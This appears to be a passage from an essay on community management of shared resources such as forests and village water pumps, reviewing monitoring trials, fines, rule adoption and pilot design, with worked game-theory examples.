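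More seriously, these counts don't show what would happen if a village adopted one of the conditions. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition. They think the villages hired guards because their forests were in trouble. Two other statistical studies, one of Himalayan forests and one of 48 irrigation systems, found that places with guards did better, but none of the three shows what effect hiring a guard would have.

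The rules and the success may also have a common cause. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argue that Ostrom's successful groups were communities whose members depended on one another, and that this is why they could satisfy the principles. If so, a village without such ties would gain little by copying the rules. Separately, a researcher who already knows that a system has survived may be more likely to describe its rules as well suited to local conditions.

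Case studies are still good at suggesting what to test. In one Nepalese forest, households hired, paid and supervised the guards themselves. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber. In a Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land at a time, so they can see what their neighbours take without paying anyone to watch.

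### Six trials of community monitoring

Slough, Rubenson and colleagues tested one of these principles in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities in six countries and compared them with 347 others. In most sites, a local organisation held a workshop, and then a team of trained monitors inspected the resource and reported to their neighbours for about a year, in return for a small payment.

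The communities with monitoring used the resource less, knew more about it and were more satisfied with it, all by modest amounts. Purohit, in a policy brief of the same title, adds that the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. Monitoring did not consistently affect people's willingness to help protect the resource.

The averages conceal large differences between sites.

| Country | Resource | Communities with and without monitoring | Result |
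|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | 81, 80 | Modest falls in pumping, better water quality |
| Peru | Forest | 39, 37 | Probably less forest loss, but imprecise |
| Liberia | Forest | 60, 60 | Better-informed households, no change in forest use |
| Uganda | Forest | 60, 50 | No overall fall in use, more loss outside the monitored area |
| Brazil | Groundwater | 80, 40 | Few communities kept up the monitoring |

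(The sixth site was in urban China, where monitors tested polluted waterways.)

In *Community-based monitoring to facilitate water management by local institutions in Costa Rica*, Bernedo Del Carpio, Alpizar and Ferraro (2021) detected a modest reduction in groundwater pumping after one year. This is the most encouraging result for a water committee, though they say it needs replication.

The Brazilian communities also depended on groundwater, but most of them never established regular monitoring. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that uptake was lower where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. Monitoring is supposed to help people cooperate, but starting it also takes some cooperation. Purohit also mentions that the partner organisations had less local presence and that the measuring instruments didn't work in every community.

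In Peru, monitors received satellite alerts of new clearings and were paid to patrol. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) estimates that the programme saved 8.4 hectares of forest per community in the first year, about half of what the comparison communities lost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19.4 hectares saved to 2.6 hectares lost. In the second year the estimate fell to 3.3 hectares, with an interval just as wide. Residents also became less willing to help protect the forest. They saw the paid patrols as a replacement for the old voluntary ones, which had suffered from free riding. Paying three people to patrol may be a good solution to that dilemma, but the voluntary patrols might not return if the money ran out.

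The Ugandan villages were close to ideal for testing accountable monitoring, because they already met most of Ostrom's other principles, at least in part, but outsiders did nearly all the monitoring. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) reports that village monitors had no detectable effect on overall forest use. Each village seems to have saved about 450 square metres of forest within the monitored area, although this result depends on the statistical method. In less closely watched forest nearby, each village lost an estimated 12,600 square metres more than it would have without the programme, so measuring only the monitored area would have made the programme look successful. The researchers tentatively conclude that people afraid of sanctions moved their cutting elsewhere.

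A related trial in Uganda sent villagers monthly text messages about the forest rules. Eisenbarth reports in *Can Reminders of Rules Induce Compliance?* that recipients knew the rules better and felt more closely watched, but that there was no evidence they complied more.

In Liberia the programme achieved much of what it set out to do, but households did not cut less. They knew more about their forest, took more part in making its rules and received more of the benefits from outside loggers. In *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia*, Christensen, Hartman and Samii (2021) had expected a social dilemma between neighbours, but found instead that chiefs made decisions about the forest without answering to anyone. They explain that overuse by competing households was not the main problem. Only about a quarter of households had recently used the forest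 for private business, and only 4% had seen a conflict over it in the past year. Roughly 30% wanted more logging or farming there.

Some programmes pay people to leave forests alone. *Incentives for climate mitigation in the land use sector* combines 11 studies of such payments and finds an average environmental improvement of 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.14 without one study from Costa Rica. The estimates range from slightly negative to 0.60. These figures can't show whether payments work better than monitoring, because the programmes ran in different places and the studies measured different outcomes.

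More ambitious programmes can also change behaviour without improving the shared resource. A four-year programme in Namibia helped communities manage their pastures and cattle together. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021), a randomised evaluation of the programme, found large and lasting improvements in eight of 13 groups of social and behavioural measures. But the condition of the land, the productivity of the cattle and household finances did not improve, and some of these outcomes got worse. This may be because the communities could not control grazing on their land.

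Others have used laboratory games as a teaching tool. In *Playing games to save water*, Ruth Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2018) had villagers in Andhra Pradesh, India, choose crops in a game where crops that needed more water earned more but drained a shared aquifer. The whole village then discussed the results. Afterwards, more of these villages adopted water registers and groundwater rules than other villages in the same programme. This comparison can't establish that the games caused the difference unless the two sets of villages were alike beforehand, and adopting a register does not by itself raise the water table.

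### A village pump as a game

Nay and Vorobeychik motivated their ranking with the upkeep of a rural water system, but the ranking covers only two-player games. Suppose instead that 50 households share a hand pump. Each is supposed to pay $1 a month, and every dollar spent on upkeep produces $3 worth of water, shared equally. The marginal per capita return (MPCR) is then 3/50, so a household gets back six cents' worth of water for each dollar it pays.

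If everyone pays, each household is $2 a month better off than if nobody does. A lone free rider gains $2.94 and a lone payer loses 94 cents. The gain from defecting, g, and the loss from cooperating alone, ℓ, are both 0.47, and the K-index is 0.52, compared with 0.42 in the example matrix. By these measures, the pump looks like an easier dilemma than the example matrix. If every household followed grim trigger, the threat of permanent collapse would sustain payment at any continuation probability above 0.32.

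Conditional cooperation is harder to sustain in a large group. If each household pays with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of a household's 49 neighbours pay in a given month is only 61%, and at 0.95 it is 8%. If households stopped paying after the first missed fee, the village would soon have no pump. The village therefore has to tolerate a few missed payments, but then every household can hope to skip its own payment without consequence.

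The next table matches what the committee can see with the parameters of the game.

| Feature of the village | Parameter | Can the committee measure it? | Can the committee change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Size of the contribution | Yes | Yes, within what poor households can afford |
| Repair speed | Multiplier and MPCR | It can count days without water but not easily value them | Partly, since it needs mechanics and spare parts |
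| Meetings | Communication | It can count attendance but not private conversations | Yes, at the cost of people's time |
| Monitoring | What people can observe | Payments are easy to record, rough handling of the pump is not | Yes, if somebody will do the work |
| Expected duration | Continuation probability, δ | Hardly, because it depends on what households expect | Very little |

Expected duration is the hardest parameter to estimate, because a household may plan to move to town or may have heard that the government will lay pipes next year. Outside help can also change the payoffs unintentionally. If people expect a charity to drill a new well whenever a pump fails, neglect harms them less, which raises P, the payoff when nobody cooperates.

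Faster repairs have only a small effect on a household's own incentive to pay. In Kenya, researchers fitted hand pumps with transmitters that showed when they had stopped working, and a maintenance team cut the average repair time from about four weeks to less than three days. *Pump-Priming Payments for Sustainable Water Services in Rural Africa* (Johanna Koehler, Patrick Thomson and Robert Hope, 2015) examines how this changed people's preferences about payment. Suppose the example pump breaks three times a year and repairs take three days instead of 27. It then works 356 days a year instead of 284. If the value of the water rises in proportion and costs stay the same, the MPCR goes from 0.060 to 0.075, so a household still loses more than 92 cents of every dollar it pays. But the gain from full cooperation rises from $2 to $2.76 a month, and quick repairs let households see what their money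 buys.

Tim Foster (2013) used data on more than 25,000 community-managed hand pumps in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Uganda to find out what predicts whether a pump works. In all three countries, pumps were more likely to be out of order if they were older, further from the district or county capital, or in a community that collected no fees. As with the evidence on forest guards, the link between fees and working pumps may not be causal. Well-organised villages may be better at both collecting money and fixing pumps, and people probably stop paying when a pump has been broken for months.

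The committee could also remove the dilemma by locking the pump and giving water only to households that pay. A free rider would then get nothing instead of $2.94. But somebody has to hold the key, and families who can't pay may go back to drinking from a pond.

### How introducing a rule can change its effect

In the game, a fine changes only the payoffs. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that people may see it differently. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents ten shekels for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals rose to about twice their previous rate. When the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later, parents went on arriving late at the higher rate.

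One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also consider that parents may not have known how the centre would react to lateness, and inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. The fine was tiny compared with monthly fees of about 1,400 shekels, so the experiment doesn't show that a large fine would have failed.

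*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed 50 experiments. Incentives often weakened people's other reasons for behaving well, which economists call crowding out, and less often strengthened them. An incentive can still work despite crowding out. If a fine would raise payment by 20 points among purely selfish households, but a loss of goodwill in the village lowers it by eight, payment still rises by 12. That loss could be enough to rank fines below meetings, though.

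According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, crowding out can happen because an incentive reveals that whoever imposed it distrusts people, suggests that the decision is a commercial one, or makes people feel controlled. They argue that a well-designed fine can avoid these effects and even strengthen goodwill. This may reconcile the day-care centres with Ostrom's graduated sanctions, which also start small. A first fine is a warning if neighbours agreed on it and everyone knows it will grow, whereas a flat fine from the management looks more like a price.

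Agreement among neighbours may itself matter. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested whether a rule works better when people choose it. Groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, then voted on whether to penalise anyone who defected on a cooperator. The penalty was large enough to make cooperation the best reply to cooperation. A computer randomly either followed the vote or ignored it and chose for the group. Everyone learned which had happened, then played ten more rounds.

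The penalty increased cooperation about 40% more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. People who vote for a penalty may be more cooperative anyway, but the computer sometimes ignored the vote, so the researchers could control for this by comparing people who had voted the same way. Part of the effect may still come from information, since members of a group that chose the penalty had learned that others wanted it.

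This complicates the use of randomised trials. Outsiders chose monitoring for the communities in the six-country study, so a village that votes for it might benefit more than those communities did. But villages might not vote for rules that would help them. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) studies this problem.

In the example matrix, suppose a reform takes 20 points from everyone who cooperates and 350 from everyone who defects.

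| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 500 → 480 | 90 → 70 |
| Defect | 800 → 450 | 200 → −150 |

The reform lowers every payoff, but it makes cooperating pay more than defecting whatever the other player does. Two players who care only about money would therefore go from 200 points each to 480. The reform still looks bad to anyone who assumes that people will behave as before. In the experiment, a majority voted against reforms of this kind. People underestimated how much others would change their behaviour, and the researchers showed that these mistaken beliefs affected their votes.

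People may be more likely to support a rule if they can try it before they vote on it. Most Stockholm residents opposed a congestion charge before the city tried one for seven months in 2006. After the trial, a narrow majority voted to keep it. A water committee could likewise adopt a late fee for six months and set the date of the vote in advance. The day-care experiment is a reason for caution, since habits formed under a bad rule can persist after the committee withdraws it.

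### From published trials to whole programmes

A committee or agency that relies on published results should expect its own effects to be smaller than the published ones. In *RCTs to Scale*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) measured this gap for nudges, such as reminders and simpler letters. They compared trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American units that test nudges for governments.

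| | Journal articles | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect on take-up | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33% | 8% |

They estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the difference. Small trials produce large effects by luck, and journals are more likely to publish those. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges themselves, so the same nudge wouldn't necessarily lose five sixths of its effect when a government adopts it. A gain of 1.4 points can also be worthwhile if it requires only rewording a letter.

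Selective publication probably also affects research on fines and water meetings, although the factor of six comes from nudges and should not be used to correct the published effects of fines or meetings. Jin and colleagues found signs of such selection in research on rewards. The six monitoring trials are less vulnerable because the researchers planned them together and reported the sites with disappointing results as well as those with good ones.

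A programme can also work better or worse as it grows. The organisation that trained monitors in 60 villages may not find enough good trainers for 600. In Uganda, people apparently moved their cutting to forests that nobody was monitoring. If every village had monitors, fewer forests would be unmonitored, so a nationwide programme could in principle do better than the trial.

### Running a programme

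Suppose a water agency is responsible for 160 villages with pumps like the one above. It should first check that the villages have the problem it wants to solve. Households may fail to pay because they expect others not to, because they are poor, because they distrust the treasurer, or because the nearest mechanic is two days away. Only the first is a problem of strategic uncertainty, which a promise from the neighbours might solve. The Liberian researchers learned from their surveys that competition between households was not driving deforestation, and a short survey beforehand would be cheaper than a year of patrols. The agency should also ask how often households already meet and what happens now to those who don't pay.

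The agency then needs a feasible range and a cost for each change. It might be able to raise the number of meetings from none to 12 a year, but the fee only from $1 to $1.50. Costs can rule out an effective measure. The monitoring in Liberia cost about $1,200 a year per community, which Christensen and colleagues regard as an upper bound for a larger programme. The 50 households in the example pay at most $600 a year in fees and would gain a net $1,200 if everyone paid. If monitoring at the Liberian cost raised payment from 60% to 80%, the village would gain $240 a year, which is $960 less than the monitoring would cost. Posting a list of who has paid might raise payment less, but it costs almost nothing.

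The next step is a pilot that varies several measures together. The agency could randomly assign monthly meetings to half the villages, a public payment list to half and a rising late fee to half, so that each of the eight combinations occurs in 20 villages. The trials in Liberia and China crossed two measures in this way. Data from every village can then be used to estimate the effects of all three measures. If payment rates in otherwise similar villages have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the average effect of each measure is about six points. Splitting the villages into four groups of 40, one for each measure and one for comparison, would give a margin of nine points.

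Interactions are harder to measure. The estimate of whether late fees work better in villages with meetings would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the pilot could miss an interaction large enough to matter. With fewer villages, the agency should test fewer measures. To learn whether it matters that villagers choose a rule themselves, it could also let some villages vote on the late fee and impose it on others. A single village can't run these experiments, but it can keep records before and after each change and compare them with a neighbouring village's.

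The agency should judge the pilot by the value of the days on which people have water, minus the cost of repairs, wages and time spent in meetings, rather than by the fees collected. Fines that go into the repair fund are a transfer rather than a loss, but the agency should check who pays them. It should also visit households that have stopped using the pump and other water sources nearby, since people may avoid a fee the way Ugandan villagers seem to have avoided the monitors.

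Finally, the agency should decide in advance when it will review the results and which results would make it change course. A review after one year is probably too early, because the estimated benefit in Peru shrank in the second year, and laboratory groups that grew from two players to four took several supergames to stop cooperating. Keeping some villages under the old rules for a second year would show whether an early gain lasts. If payment improves but pumps still stand idle for a month at a time, the agency should keep the fee rules as they are and find more mechanics.
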